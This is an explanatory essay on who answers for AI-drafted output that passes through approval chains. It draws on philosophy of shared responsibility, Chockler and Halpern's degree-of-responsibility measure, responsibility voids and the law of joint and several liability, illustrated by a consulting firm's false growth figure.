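# Who answers for AI output when several people direct, check and approve it

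## The argument for an approval chain, and the worry about it

Organisations that use AI systems to draft reports, letters or decisions often pass the output through several people before anyone relies on it. One person instructs the system, another checks the output, someone more senior approves it, and each of them leaves a record. This sequence of people with documented roles is an *approval chain*. Anyone in it who directs, checks or approves AI output is a *supervisor*, whatever their rank. The *audit trail* is the time-ordered record of who did what to an output and when, and a *sign-off* is a person's recorded approval of an output under their own name. The argument for an approval chain is that it keeps every supervisor answerable for what goes out. The worry is that when enough people are involved, nobody ends up answering for it.

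In a hypothetical case, an analyst at a consulting firm asks an AI system to draft a report for a client who wants to buy a small manufacturer. The draft puts the manufacturer's sales growth last year at 14 percent, but the true figure, in the manufacturer's accounts, is 4 percent. The analyst does not open the accounts. A reviewer corrects some wording and confirms that the sums add up, but does not trace the growth figure to its source. A manager reads the summary page and signs off. The head of the department, who designed this process a year earlier and still owns it, never sees the report. The client relies on the report, pays too much, and finds out months later. The audit trail has three entries, which give the name and time for the draft, the review and the approval.

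### What it means to answer for the figure

"Answering for" the 14 percent could mean at least four things, and people who disagree about approval chains are sometimes talking about different ones.

Accountability is the broadest term. The public-administration scholar Mark Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), defined it as a relationship between an actor and a forum, which is whoever judges the actor, such as a superior, a court, an auditor or a professional body. The actor must explain and justify some conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. All of these have to be present. Under this definition, publishing information without a specific forum to examine it is only transparency.

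Scholars have disagreed about the last element. Some would count reporting, justifying and debating as enough. Bovens insists on consequences, though only on their possibility, since that is what separates being held to account from merely handing over information. (Bovens also prefers "consequences" to "sanctions", because an ombudsman with no power to punish can still get people redress.)

An approval chain contains several of these relationships at once. Bovens points out that middle managers in a hierarchy are both actor and forum. The manager in the example can therefore demand an explanation from the analyst and also owe one to the department head. The client, who lost the money, normally deals with the firm rather than with any of these people individually.

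Answerability is the part of accountability that involves owing an explanation, whether or not a penalty follows. The distinction matters for audit trails because Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, a paper about who controls frontier AI development, argue that a record by itself provides only answerability. Accountability also requires that the explanation can have consequences, such as a correction, a change in the institution or a sanction. If the manager asks the reviewer why nobody traced the growth figure, the reviewer is answerable, but is accountable only if something could follow from the reply.

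Liability is legal exposure to damages, a sanction or a penalty, and its conditions are narrow and technical. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) lists what a negligence claim needs in common-law countries: a duty of care, a breach of it, harm that the breach caused, and harm of a kind within the scope of the duty. An employer can also be liable for an employee's wrong without having done anything wrong itself. So the firm may have to compensate the client for the analyst's mistake, while the analyst pays nothing.

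Porter and colleagues also give conditions for blameworthiness, which is a moral matter. The person must have been a cause of the outcome, been able in practice to choose otherwise, been in a position to foresee the consequences, and fallen short of a moral duty or of the care we expect people to show each other.

The test they adopt for being a cause is very easy to meet. An act or omission is a cause if it is a necessary element of some set of conditions that together suffice for the result. The analyst's failure to look, the reviewer's failure to trace and the manager's quick read all qualify, so blame depends mainly on the other conditions for blame. Suppose the department head's process allows four minutes per review and gives reviewers no access to company accounts. The reviewer still owes an explanation, and has a good one, since tracing the figure was not possible. The department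 head then looks more blameworthy than the reviewer, despite never having seen the report.

### Why the AI system does not answer

So far, none of this responsibility has been assigned to the AI system that produced the number. Porter and colleagues note that no legal system treats AI systems as legal persons, so AI systems can have no legal duties or liability. They also argue that AI systems are not moral agents, because they cannot choose to act otherwise than they do. King (2026) gives a more practical reason in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*: an AI system cannot lose a job or a professional licence, go to prison, or compensate anyone. It therefore cannot face the consequences in Bovens's definition. The system could give a fluent explanation of why it wrote 14 percent, but King warns that language models can produce persuasive explanations that do not reflect how they reached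 their output.

In a dissenting line of research, Cranefield and Oren (2026) ask in *Designing for Accountable Agents* what it would take for software agents to give accounts of their conduct, demand accounts from one another, and adjust to the threat of sanctions. Their research agenda concerns systems in which many agents interact, and it might make those systems behave better, but it would not give the client anyone to sue.

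Human approval does not shift the duty away from the organisation either. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of a reviewer who approves three hundred proposals a day from an AI agent that services loans, including some to freeze customers' accounts. Under the EU's AI Act, human oversight is a control that the deploying organisation must put in place, whereas under European data-protection law the organisation remains accountable even when an employee clicks "approve". The book offers this as a proposition, since no court has yet apportioned responsibility between the organisation behind an AI agent and the person who reviews the agent's work.

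### The argument in five premises

That leaves the people and the firm. The case for the approval chain is a case about the people, and it runs as follows.

1. Each role in the chain carries a defined duty.
2. The organisation records each act as it happens.
3. The record lets an outsider match a failure to the person who failed.
4. Each failure brings its full consequence, and not a fraction of it.
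5. Knowing all this, each person takes care.

Therefore every supervisor stays answerable, however many of them there are.

In the example, the firm's rules would require the analyst to source every figure, the reviewer to trace each one, the manager to confirm that the tracing happened, and the department head to keep the process workable. If an investigator found from the audit trail that the reviewer had ticked a box marked "figures traced" without opening the accounts, the reviewer would get the same warning as a lone checker, even though the manager had also failed to confirm the tracing. A reviewer who expected that warning would open the accounts, and the false figure would not reach the client.

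The premises about duty, record and matching are enough for the conclusion as worded, because they establish who has to explain what. The full-consequence premise turns this answerability into accountability by attaching consequences to it. The premise about care is a prediction about behaviour, and it depends on people believing the other four beforehand. The conclusion does not strictly need it, but it is the main reason an organisation would want the chain. If people take no more care, the firm has four people to question and as many false figures as before.

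Many recent works on AI governance make part of this argument, and many of them use a *RACI matrix*, a table that marks each role as Responsible, Accountable, Consulted or Informed for each task. *The SMART+ Framework for AI Systems* (2025) combines such a matrix with sign-offs and audit trails so that every AI decision can be traced to defined human roles. *HADA* (2025) fills one in for a tool that makes loan decisions, with roles such as chief credit officer, data scientist and AI audit manager, and describes the result as a defensible audit trail for regulators. *Compliant with Local Controls, Collectively Discriminatory* (2026) addresses a harder case in finance, where AI agents that each pass their own checks together produce a discriminatory result. It proposes tracing every such outcome to a named human role, following the logic of rules that make senior managers in finance personally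 accountable.

King's version is a "responsibility map", which an institution draws up before it deploys an autonomous scientific system. The map names who may approve each type of experiment, monitor it while it runs, and halt the system. It also names who checks the conclusions, investigates failures and reports incidents, and it specifies where legal and ethical accountability lies.

These proposals support some of the five premises better than others. A matrix mostly supplies the defined duties, and by the usual convention it marks only one role as Accountable for each task, not "every supervisor". On whether consequences stay whole, *Shaping the Digital Future of ErUM Research* (2026), from German research on the universe and matter, comes close to the argument's wording. It states that accountability for a team's results is shared, while each individual remains responsible for their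 own contribution.

Rosenbacke and colleagues go further towards real consequences by calling for a named person on every consequential decision and a public review when something goes seriously wrong. The record would name anyone who overrode a warning. They say the purpose of naming people is to stop committees from obscuring who made a decision, not to blame one person for an institution's failure. The review would judge the decision on what was known and disclosed at the time, so someone who made a reasonable decision that turned out badly could use the record in their defence.

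Several supporters also attach a condition to the premise about duties, which is that reviewers must be able to carry them out. *The Integrator Advantage* (2026), a paper on AI agents in small and medium-sized companies, assigns responsibility for an agent-prepared invoice to the finance department, which owns the booking and the payment. But it adds that a human reviewer needs time, criteria, access to evidence, training and the authority to reject, and is otherwise "formally responsible but practically powerless". King makes a similar point about nominal approvers. The reviewer with four minutes and no access to the accounts has a defined duty only on paper, and it is hard to see how the rest of the argument could follow from that.

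### The problem of many hands

The worry is older than AI. In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, the political theorist Dennis Thompson (1980) called it the problem of many hands. He argued that so many officials contribute in so many ways to a government's decisions that it is difficult to assign moral responsibility to any of them.

Thompson's 1980 article defends personal responsibility. It rejects two common ways around the problem, holding the person at the top responsible for everything and holding the whole group responsible together. Its two tests for personal responsibility are whether the person's act or omission was a cause of the outcome, and whether the person acted in ignorance or under compulsion.

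Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*, shows how many of the usual excuses fail these tests. If "someone else would have done it" excused the analyst, it would also excuse every colleague who would have pasted in the same figure, and nobody would be responsible. So Thompson counts an act as a cause if it would have been necessary for the result had no other sufficient act been present. Ignorance is also a weak excuse. The manager did not know that the growth figure was false but should have known that mistakes of that kind were likely, which is enough to hold the manager responsible. Thompson also recommends describing the failure narrowly, because even if no single person caused the client's overpayment, somebody failed to trace a number.

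Thompson concedes that even after everyone has received the blame they deserve, the harm an organisation has done may be larger than all the individual faults added together. The proposed remedy is to appoint particular people to oversee how the organisation works and to fix its structure, so that next time it is clear who had the job. Thompson admits that this means creating more hands, with more precisely defined responsibilities. This is close to an approval chain, provided the chain really includes the department head.

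Bovens approaches the same problem from the position of an outsider trying to work out who did what. In the example, this outsider is the client, who has four options: hold the firm as a whole responsible, let the department head take the blame for everyone, blame any member of the team, or judge each person on their actual contribution. Bovens thinks the last option is by far the most morally adequate, and the five premises rely on it. It is also the most demanding, because somebody has to establish what each person contributed, which isn't necessary if the client sues the firm.

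Helen Nissenbaum, a philosopher of technology, brought the problem to computing in the 1990s. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* cites her work as an attempt to move attention from liability towards accountability and answerability. Her 1996 essay identified four barriers to accountability: many hands, the habit of treating bugs as inevitable, the use of the computer as a scapegoat, and ownership of software without liability for it. A standard illustration is the Therac-25, a radiation-therapy machine that killed and injured patients in the 1980s. Ethics Unwrapped, a teaching site at the University of Texas, attributes the failures to two software errors, a failed microswitch and fewer safety features than earlier models had. Each of the many people involved could reason that their own part was too small to make them responsible. All four barriers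 have counterparts in the consulting firm: two other people handled the report, these systems always make some mistakes, the AI made the number up, and the vendor's terms disclaim responsibility for errors.

*AI and the Diffusion of Responsibility*, a March 2026 column in the Canadian legal magazine Slaw, reports that when executives and lawyers were asked who is responsible for AI risk, they tended to reply "We have a committee", "IT says it's fine" or "We trust our people to use it responsibly". These are one columnist's conversations, so they are weak evidence of how common the pattern is. They also describe organisations where nobody has assigned the duties, and a defender of approval chains can fairly reply that the chains are meant to assign them. It is harder for the defender to answer cases where everyone had a role, the trail is complete, and the false figure still went out.

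### Four claims inside the worry

Medsker and Virmani (2026) write in *The accountability vacuum* that when an AI agent causes harm, "the failure is everyone's and no one's". "Everyone's" and "no one's" are different diagnoses, and there are at least two more. Under all of them, a firm can still make its supervisors explain themselves, but the explaining does not lead to a sound judgement, a meaningful consequence, or better checking.

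One claim is that nobody can show who was at fault. The trail has the entry "reviewed, 16:40" but no record of what the review covered, and the analyst and the reviewer each thought tracing figures was the other's job. This claim goes against the matching premise. Clearer duties and more detailed records would help if somebody was at fault and the evidence is missing, but not, at least after the event, if the duties were so vague that nobody breached one.

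A different claim is that each person is at fault only a little. Here the facts may be completely known: one skipped lookup, one untraced number, one hasty read, and a very large loss. Better logs would change nothing. The claim is also ambiguous. It may mean that each slip was small in itself, which would be just as true of a person working alone. Or it may mean that each person's fault shrinks because others share it, and only this second reading contradicts the full-consequence premise. (The law can keep the consequence whole even where fault is shared: under joint and several liability, the injured party may recover the entire loss from any one of those liable.)

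Another claim is that each person tries less. The reviewer skims because the manager will look, and the manager signs because the reviewer has looked. Psychologists call this *diffusion of responsibility*, the tendency of people to do less when others could also act. It happens before the error, so it could occur even in a firm with perfect records and severe penalties. The claim contradicts the premise about care. That premise is a prediction, so testing it takes experiments and workplace data rather than philosophical argument about who deserves blame.

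The remaining claim is that the wrong person is blamed, typically a *moral crumple zone*, meaning someone near the automated system who had little power to prevent the failure. Porter and colleagues observe that the nearest human operator is often not the most culpable, and that singling out this person can hide the faults of those further up. This claim is almost the opposite of the claim that nobody can find a culprit, because here the firm finds one quickly. For example, it might dismiss the reviewer who had four minutes per report, based on an audit trail that lists three people but not the department head.

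## Is responsibility a fixed amount that gets divided?

If each person's fault shrinks because others share it, then responsibility must come in a fixed amount. The false growth figure would create a certain amount of it, which the analyst, the reviewer and the manager would split. A firm that added another checker would make these three less responsible without changing anything they did. People often talk as if this were so when they speak of apportioning responsibility, shifting it onto someone else, or accepting their share of it.

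Philosophers call this assumption the *pie fallacy*. Michael Zimmerman argued against it in *Sharing Responsibility* (1985). He accepted that several people can be responsible for one outcome but denied that any of them is less responsible merely because the others are responsible too. On this view, the reviewer's responsibility depends on how much their conduct contributed to the outcome, how much control they had over it, and how foreseeable it was. In principle, all three can be assessed without considering how responsible the manager is.

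Other people can still affect how responsible a reviewer is. If the department head allows four minutes per review, the reviewer has less control and is less responsible. But the reviewer is excused by the lack of time, whatever caused it. A software fault that closed the file after four minutes would excuse the reviewer just as much, even though nobody else would take on the responsibility the reviewer no longer had.

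Zimmerman considered cases like one in which a gunman shoots and kills someone. Suppose a second gunman fires at the same moment, and either bullet would have been enough to kill. The first gunman has done exactly what he did before, with the same intention and the same result. If responsibility were a fixed amount split between them, he would have halved his own share by bringing a second gunman.

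The same mistake can occur when one person puts pressure on another. A manager who orders a reviewer to skip the tracing may be fully responsible for what follows, but that alone doesn't excuse the reviewer, because being fully responsible is different from being solely responsible. Whether the reviewer has a good excuse depends on how much choice the order left them.

### Parfit's rescue missions

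Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, argued against a similar calculation, the "share-of-the-total" view. On this view, when several people together produce a benefit, each has produced an equal part of it. If four people save a hundred lives, each has saved twenty-five.

Parfit tested the share-of-the-total view with two imaginary rescues. In one, floodwater has trapped a hundred miners, and the weight of four people on a platform will raise the lift that saves them. You could be one of the four or go elsewhere and save ten other people on your own. If you go, a fifth person will take your place on the platform. On the share-of-the-total view, joining counts as saving twenty-five lives and leaving as saving ten, so you should join. But if you join, the ten die, when all 110 people could have been saved.

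In the other rescue there is no fifth person, and if any of the four stays away, all hundred die. You could instead save fifty people elsewhere. On this view, you should leave, since fifty is more than your share of twenty-five, but then only fifty people are saved instead of a hundred. So the view can overrate or underrate a contribution, depending on what the others would have done. Parfit instead asks what difference one's own act makes. When all four people are indispensable, each makes a difference of a hundred lives. These differences add up to four hundred, but they don't have to add up to the number of lives saved. *Everyone's Making This Obvious Mistake All The Time*, a blog post defending Parfit's point, argues that if a debater wins by the votes of two judges out of three, the debater and both of those judges each made the whole difference.

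These cases are about deciding what to do, so they apply to a checker deciding whether to trace a figure, though the client's question is whom to blame afterwards. Suppose a false figure will cost the client $400,000 and any one of four people could catch it by tracing it. Each person's check is worth $400,000 if nobody else is going to trace the figure, and nothing if somebody else certainly will. The share-of-the-total view would wrongly put its worth at $100,000 in both cases.

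The two gunmen are a problem for Parfit's test, which counts only the difference one person makes. Each can truthfully say that his bullet made no difference, since the victim would have died anyway. Parfit answered that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together cause harm, even if it makes no difference by itself. That seems right about the gunmen, but it gives up the test's simple rule.

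### The best case for shrinking shares

The opposing view is sometimes called "dilutionism", as in the title of *Shared responsibility and ethical dilutionism* (1985). *From Individual to Collective Responsibility* (2019) describes one version, the "dilution principle", as a natural view. Under this principle, each group member's moral responsibility is proportional to that member's causal contribution to the harm. The principle therefore requires a way to measure causal contributions. In *Degrees of Causation* (2009), Braham and van Hees, two philosophers who use game theory, argued that such a measure is possible. They start from the same easily met test of causation that Porter and colleagues adopt.

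The best argument for dilution doesn't assume that responsibility is a fixed amount. In a variant of the gunmen case, the victim is unusually tough and it takes two bullets to kill him. Each gunman is then only part of the cause of death, so each seems less responsible for it than a lone killer would be. The same would be true of the first gunman if the second bullet had come from a gun that fell off a shelf and went off. He is less responsible because his shot alone would not have killed the victim, and it doesn't matter whether a person fired the other one.

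Zimmerman rejected even this. A shot does harm only if other conditions hold, such as the victim's not wearing a bulletproof vest, and Zimmerman saw no reason to treat a second gunman differently from a missing vest. The usual reply is that when we assign responsibility, we treat what is normal as background and count only departures from it as causes. People normally don't wear bulletproof vests, but second gunmen are rare.

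The reply is plausible, but it has the odd consequence that the reviewer's responsibility for failing to trace the number depends on whether the manager's quick read was normal. In a firm where every manager reads only the summary page, the quick read is background, and the reviewer looks wholly responsible for the false figure going out. In a firm where managers usually read everything, the quick read is a second cause, and the reviewer looks partly responsible. If "normal" means what the firm's rules require, though, the quick read is abnormal in both firms.

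Even if the dilutionist is right about the tough victim, it isn't obvious that either gunman deserves less blame. Neither knew that one bullet would not be enough, and each did everything a lone murderer does. Likewise, a reviewer who ticks "figures traced" without opening the accounts has broken the same duty, with the same knowledge, however many other people also failed. Under the full-consequence premise, the warning is for that failure, not for a share of the client's loss, so the premise can hold even if responsibility for the loss shrinks. Compensation, however, is a fixed total. The client lost a definite sum and should not recover it three times over, so if one person pays more, the others can pay less, and legal systems have several rules for this.

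### A way to put numbers on it

*Responsibility and Blame*, a 2004 paper by the computer scientists Chockler and Halpern, proposes a definition of degrees of responsibility precise enough to apply to an approval chain.

They start from the familiar idea that an act caused an outcome if the outcome would not have happened without it. This gives strange results when there are votes to spare. If a candidate wins 11–0, no voter could have changed the result alone, so by this test nobody caused the victory. Chockler and Halpern therefore allow some of the other facts to change first. An act is a cause if, after some such changes, the outcome depends on it. (There are further conditions, mainly to exclude acts that would have mattered only if something else had not got there first.) The act's degree of responsibility is then

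$$\frac{1}{k+1}$$

where *k* is the smallest number of other changes needed before this act decides the outcome. An act that is not a cause scores 0.

In the 11–0 election, five other voters would have to switch sides, making the vote 6–5, before a given voter's choice became decisive. So *k* is 5 and each voter scores 1/6. In a 6–5 win, each vote in the majority is already decisive, so *k* is 0 and each of those six voters scores 1. The five who voted for the loser score 0. In a 1001–0 win, each voter scores 1/501.

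The scores add up to 6 in the 6–5 election and to 11/6 in the 11–0 election, so they are not shares of a fixed total. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014), a later restatement of the measure, also warns that the scores do not behave like probabilities, although they lie between 0 and 1.

An approval chain is a kind of vote on whether to release an output. Suppose the rule requires *m* approvals, and *a* people approve an output that contains an error. Then *a* − *m* of the other approvers would have to withhold approval before any one person's approval became decisive, so each approver scores 1/(*a* − *m* + 1). The scores for four checkers who all approve are as follows.

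| Rule for releasing the output | Other changes needed (*k*) | Score of each approver |
|---|---|---|
| All four must approve | 0 | 1 |
| Any three must approve | 1 | 1/2 |
| Any two must approve | 2 | 1/3 |
| Any one is enough | 3 | 1/4 |

If all four must approve, any one of them could have stopped the error, so each is as responsible on this measure as a lone checker would be, and the same would be true of forty checkers. If one approval is enough, forty checkers who all approve score 1/40 each. The score therefore depends on how many approvals there were beyond the number required, not on the number of checkers alone. In the consulting firm, the analyst, the reviewer and the manager could each have stopped the false figure by doing their part, so each scores 1.

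The scores flip if we ask who deserves credit for *stopping* an error. If all four people must approve and all four object, three of the objections were unnecessary, so each objector scores 1/4. If one approval is enough, all four have to object, so each objector scores 1. Chockler and Halpern point out that a low score is good in engineering because it means the system can lose a component and still work. A chain in which everyone has a veto therefore has plenty of backup against errors, and when an error does get out, any one of the people who approved it could have stopped it.

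This depends on the vetoes being real. If the manager would have sent the report out over the reviewer's objection, the reviewer could not have stopped it. Timing can matter too. Chockler and Halpern discuss an example in which two children, Suzy and Billy, both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks it, but Billy's would have broken it otherwise. Billy scores 0, and Suzy scores 1 or 1/2, depending on whether the model includes the possibility that Billy throws and misses. If one approval is enough to release a report, a colleague who approves it ten minutes later scores 0, like Billy, despite being just as careless as the first approver.

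### What the scores leave out

The measure takes no account of duty. *A Difference-Making Framework for Intuitive Judgments of Responsibility* (Lagnado and Gerstenberg) quotes a report about a candidate for the city council in Walton, Kentucky, who tied with his opponent on 669 votes each. His wife had not had time to vote, and he had told her not to bother. Her vote would have been decisive, so on this measure she scores 1 for the tie, but so does every other supporter who stayed at home. Braham and van Hees (2009) mention a similar puzzle in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*. A friend promises to water your plant but forgets, and it dies. The plant would have survived if the friend had watered it, but also if the Queen of England had. They solve the puzzle by deciding beforehand whose conduct is in question. Defined duties serve this purpose in an organisation. Without them, anyone at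 the consulting firm who could have opened the accounts would score 1.

The measure also doesn't reflect what people knew, so Chockler and Halpern define a separate "degree of blame". They take the degree of responsibility an act would have in each situation the person considered possible beforehand, then average these, weighting each by how likely the person thought that situation was. In their example, only one marksman in a firing squad of ten has live bullets, and none of them knows which one. The marksman with live bullets has degree of responsibility 1 for the death and the others have 0, but each of the ten has degree of blame 1/10.

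Suppose a reviewer believes that one draft in ten contains a false figure and that the manager catches half of these. If the reviewer passes a draft without tracing its figures, their degree of blame for letting a false figure out is 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05. If they thought the manager never caught any, it would be 0.1. Trusting the manager therefore halves the reviewer's blame, which is roughly the excuse that worries critics of approval chains. Chockler and Halpern offer an answer when they discuss a doctor who prescribes a drug without knowing its side effects. They note that a lawyer could argue for using the beliefs the doctor should have had. By that standard, a reviewer who should have known that the manager reads only the summary page has a degree of blame of 0.1.

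The score doesn't measure fault either. Chockler and Halpern deliberately leave out intentions and the alternatives a person had, though they consider both necessary for moral judgements. A reviewer who made a reasonable mistake can therefore have the same score as one who lied about tracing the figure.

The size of a contribution is also hard to account for. Chockler and Halpern describe a porch that can hold 999 pounds and collapses after one person puts 900 pounds of garbage on it and another puts 100. They write that each person's degree of responsibility is 1/2 and suggest weights to make the first person more responsible. But by their own definition both should have a degree of 1, since the porch would have stood if either had stayed away, and their weighted formula also gives 1 for both.

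A deeper objection is that the measure ranks the two gunmen cases in the wrong order. Each gunman scores 1/2 when either bullet would have killed the victim, and 1 when it takes both. The dilutionist argument about the tough victim implies the opposite ranking, in which each gunman is fully responsible when his bullet was enough and only partly responsible when it took both. Applied to approval chains, that argument would make people less responsible where everyone has a veto, because the error could get out only if all of them approved it, and fully responsible where one approval is enough.

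Each side has a point. When only four people could have stopped an error, and any one of them could have done it alone, it would be strange to tell each that they are a quarter responsible. It would be just as strange to hold someone less responsible for an approval that was enough to release the error because three colleagues were also careless. Chockler and Halpern concede that "degree of criticality" might have been a better name for what they measure. Under that name, a score of 1/4 means that one person's refusal would not have stopped the error. That is a reason to change the approval rule, but it does not excuse the approval.

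They also concede that a voter who wins 100–99 may feel less responsible than one who wins 1–0, although both score 1. To capture this feeling, they mention work on a definition based on the *Shapley value*, a game-theory method for dividing a total among the people who produced it. That definition would again treat responsibility as a fixed amount to be divided, and a critic of the pie fallacy would say the voter's feeling makes the same mistake.

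### When everyone did their part

So far somebody has always done something wrong. A harder case is one in which the outcome is bad and nobody is at fault. Philosophers call this a *responsibility void*. ("Responsibility gap" can mean the same thing. But as *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making* explains, it can also refer to harm by something that lacks moral agency, often an AI system.)

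A standard example comes from Philip Pettit and Christian List's work on group decisions. Three employees must decide whether everyone should take a pay cut to fund a safety measure. They agree that the cut is justified only if the danger is serious, the measure would work, and the loss of pay is bearable. They vote on each condition separately.

| | Serious danger? | Would it work? | Bearable loss? | Own view of the pay cut |
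|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employee A | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Employee B | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Employee C | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

A majority answers "yes" to every question, so under the rule the pay cut goes ahead, although all three employees oppose it. If it turns out badly, each can say that they answered honestly and were against it. Pettit concluded that the group can be responsible for such a decision when none of its members is.

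The same thing could happen with AI output. Suppose three reviewers each tick boxes for whether a draft report's figures have sources, whether its reasoning holds up and whether it answers the client's question, and a program releases the report if every box has at least two ticks. If each reviewer finds a different defect, every box still gets two ticks, and the program releases a report that all three reviewers would have held back.

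In *Voids or Fragmentation*, Braham and van Hees return to their argument from *Responsibility Voids* (2011) that this kind of void is less common than it looks. They hold a person responsible for an outcome if the person acted autonomously, contributed causally, and had a reasonable alternative with a lower chance of contributing. Voting "no" on every question was such an alternative for Employee A. A void appears only if we think A was morally obliged to answer each question truthfully, but Braham and van Hees think strategic voting can be reasonable.

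Their reply works better for committees than for approval chains. A reviewer who marks a sourced figure as unsourced to block the report falsifies the audit trail that the whole argument depends on. It would be better to add a "do not release" box that any reviewer can tick. A reviewer who thinks the report should not go out then has an honest way to stop it, and is responsible if they don't use it.

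Allowing strategic votes doesn't remove every void, either. Suppose three experts advise on a farming policy that should go ahead only if it creates no inequality among farmers and produces a surplus exactly when the country needs one. All three report no inequality, a surplus and no need for one, so the policy fails. An expert who wanted to save it could not have known which false answer would help. Denying the surplus would help if the others found no need for it, but would hurt if they found a need. Voids of this kind can't arise when a "yes" on any given question, if it affects the decision at all, always pushes it in the same direction.

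Responsibility voids can also occur without a vote. In another example from Braham and van Hees, two friends arrange to meet but forget to say where. There are two equally likely places, and they go to different ones. Neither could have made this less likely by choosing differently. Braham and van Hees now admit that their earlier reasons for not worrying about voids are "not very convincing" outside committees.

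They also prove that if a way of making decisions never produces a void, then either one person can force any outcome or responsibility will sometimes fragment, meaning that different people are responsible for different features of the result. In their example, a hiring committee chooses between Ben and Alice, who both work on social choice theory, and Charlie, an econometrician. The chair breaks a tie in favour of Ben and is the only person responsible for every feature of the result. The member who voted for Alice is partly responsible for the department's hiring a social choice theorist, but not for its hiring a man, and the reverse is true of the member who voted for Charlie.

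Fragmentation is mostly welcome in an approval chain, because the argument for the chain requires the analyst to answer for the missing source and the reviewer for the missing check. The drawback, according to Braham and van Hees, is that outsiders have to decide how much each feature matters before they can compare one person's responsibility with another's, and anyone who wants to avoid blame can contest that decision.

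A genuine void is more of a problem. Everyone in the chain can still explain what they did, so answerability survives, but their explanations show that nobody failed. There is no individual failure for the audit trail to reveal or for a consequence to follow. The five premises cover harm that results from somebody's failure, but they don't show that all harm does.

One reply is to look for earlier failures. A common example of a possible void is the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that capsized in 1987 after sailing with its bow doors open. Senior employees were prosecuted for manslaughter, but the case failed partly because communication in the company was so poor that nobody could prove they had known about earlier incidents with open doors. But if someone had the job of making sure such reports reached them, that person's earlier failure was also a cause. Similarly, someone chose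 the rule that releases a report when every box has two ticks. Whether that person was at fault depends on whether the problem was foreseeable, and Pettit's example at least makes it easier to foresee.

Sometimes a review of what went wrong finds only small faults. Da Silva (2024), in *Responsibility Gaps*, describes the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill as a possible example, in which individuals are responsible but their combined responsibility seems too small for the harm. Judging it too small comes close to the pie fallacy again, because it assumes that a large harm must come with equally large responsibility, when large harms can follow from small faults or from none.

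Pettit responds by holding the group itself responsible. The client in the consulting case could then blame the firm for using a release rule that ignores what its reviewers think, even if each reviewer filled in the boxes honestly and whoever wrote the rule had no reason to expect trouble.

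## How the law splits liability among several people

Suppose the false growth figure costs the client $900,000. To leave employers out for now, suppose also that the analyst, the reviewer and the manager are independent professionals whom the client can sue directly. A court finds all three negligent and assigns 50 percent of the fault to the analyst, 30 percent to the reviewer and 20 percent to the manager.

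Under *several liability* ("several" here means "separate"), each person pays only their own share, so the analyst owes $450,000, the reviewer $270,000 and the manager $180,000. The client has to collect from all three to recover the full loss.

Under *joint and several liability*, the client can collect the whole $900,000 from any one of them, even the manager, who is least at fault. A *right of contribution* then lets the manager reclaim $450,000 from the analyst and $270,000 from the reviewer. Everyone ends up paying the same as under several liability, but the manager, rather than the client, has to collect from the other two. Kornhauser and Revesz (1998) note in *Joint Tortfeasors* that contribution sometimes divides the loss equally rather than by fault, which here would make each share $300,000.

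The choice of rule matters most when one of the liable people can't pay. If the analyst is bankrupt, several liability leaves the client $450,000 short. Under joint and several liability, the reviewer and the manager must cover that shortfall, and legal systems differ on how they divide it.

| | Analyst pays | Reviewer pays | Manager pays | Client recovers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several liability, everyone can pay | $450,000 | $270,000 | $180,000 | $900,000 |
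| Joint and several with contribution by fault, everyone can pay | $450,000 | $270,000 | $180,000 | $900,000 |
| Several liability, analyst bankrupt | $0 | $270,000 | $180,000 | $450,000 |
| Joint and several, analyst bankrupt, others split the shortfall by fault | $0 | $540,000 | $360,000 | $900,000 |
| Joint and several, analyst bankrupt, client sues the manager, who can reclaim only the reviewer's own share | $0 | $270,000 | $630,000 | $900,000 |

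Failing to prove a claim against one defendant has much the same effect as that defendant's bankruptcy. Kornhauser and Revesz consider a $100 claim against two equally at-fault defendants, where the claimant has an independent 50 percent chance of winning against each. Under several liability, the claimant recovers $50 on average. Under joint and several liability, the average rises to $75, because winning against either defendant is enough to recover the full $100.

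The burden of this falls mostly on whoever was less at fault. If one defendant bears 25 percent of the fault and the other 75 percent, their expected payments are $31.25 and $43.75. (The chapter misprints the second figure as $42.75.) The first defendant has a third of the other's fault but more than two thirds of the other's expected payment. Whether that is unfair depends on why the claimant might lose. If both defendants were at fault but the evidence is hard to get, joint and several liability brings their payments closer to the harm they did. If it is doubtful that they were at fault at all, joint and several liability makes them pay too much.

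An audit trail can produce this kind of lopsided proof. If it shows that the reviewer ticked "figures traced" but not what the analyst opened, the client may be able to prove only the reviewer's fault. The reviewer would then owe the whole $900,000, and to recover any of it would have to prove the analyst's fault, which the client could not do.

### When the employer pays

Because the three people in the example are employees, the client can sue the firm for the whole $900,000 under *vicarious liability*, which makes an employer pay for wrongs its employees commit in the course of their work. The firm then decides what to do about the analyst, the reviewer and the manager.

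Vicarious liability doesn't usually extend to independent contractors. If the firm had hired an outside checker, it might still be liable under a *nondelegable duty*, a legal duty that stays with its holder even when someone else does the work. The firm would then be liable for its own breach, whereas vicarious liability is for someone else's. In English law, for example, an employer has a duty to provide a safe workplace, and hiring a competent contractor to maintain the machines doesn't discharge it. Whether a consulting firm owes a client a nondelegable duty to get the figures right depends on the country and the contract. A contractual promise that the figures are accurate has a similar effect, since the firm breaks the promise no matter who made the mistake.

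Vicarious liability adds a defendant who can pay, but the employee remains liable too. *Economic Analysis of Joint and Several Liability* gives the example of securities fraud in the United States, where a firm can be jointly and severally liable with the officers or directors responsible. A client who has lost $900,000 will usually sue the firm, because it has the money and the insurance. Some legal systems let the firm reclaim the payment from the employee, while others restrict this. Firms seldom try, because the employee probably can't pay and the attempt would alarm the other employees.

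The reviewer can therefore be on record as at fault for a very large loss and pay nothing towards it. The reviewer still faces whatever discipline the firm chooses, such as a warning, a lost bonus or dismissal, and any rules that apply to individuals directly, like Rule 11 for American lawyers who sign court filings or the duties of senior managers in British finance. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) describes the same arrangement in regulated industries, where the organisation is responsible for compliance and its employees are responsible to it, and only sometimes to the regulator as well.

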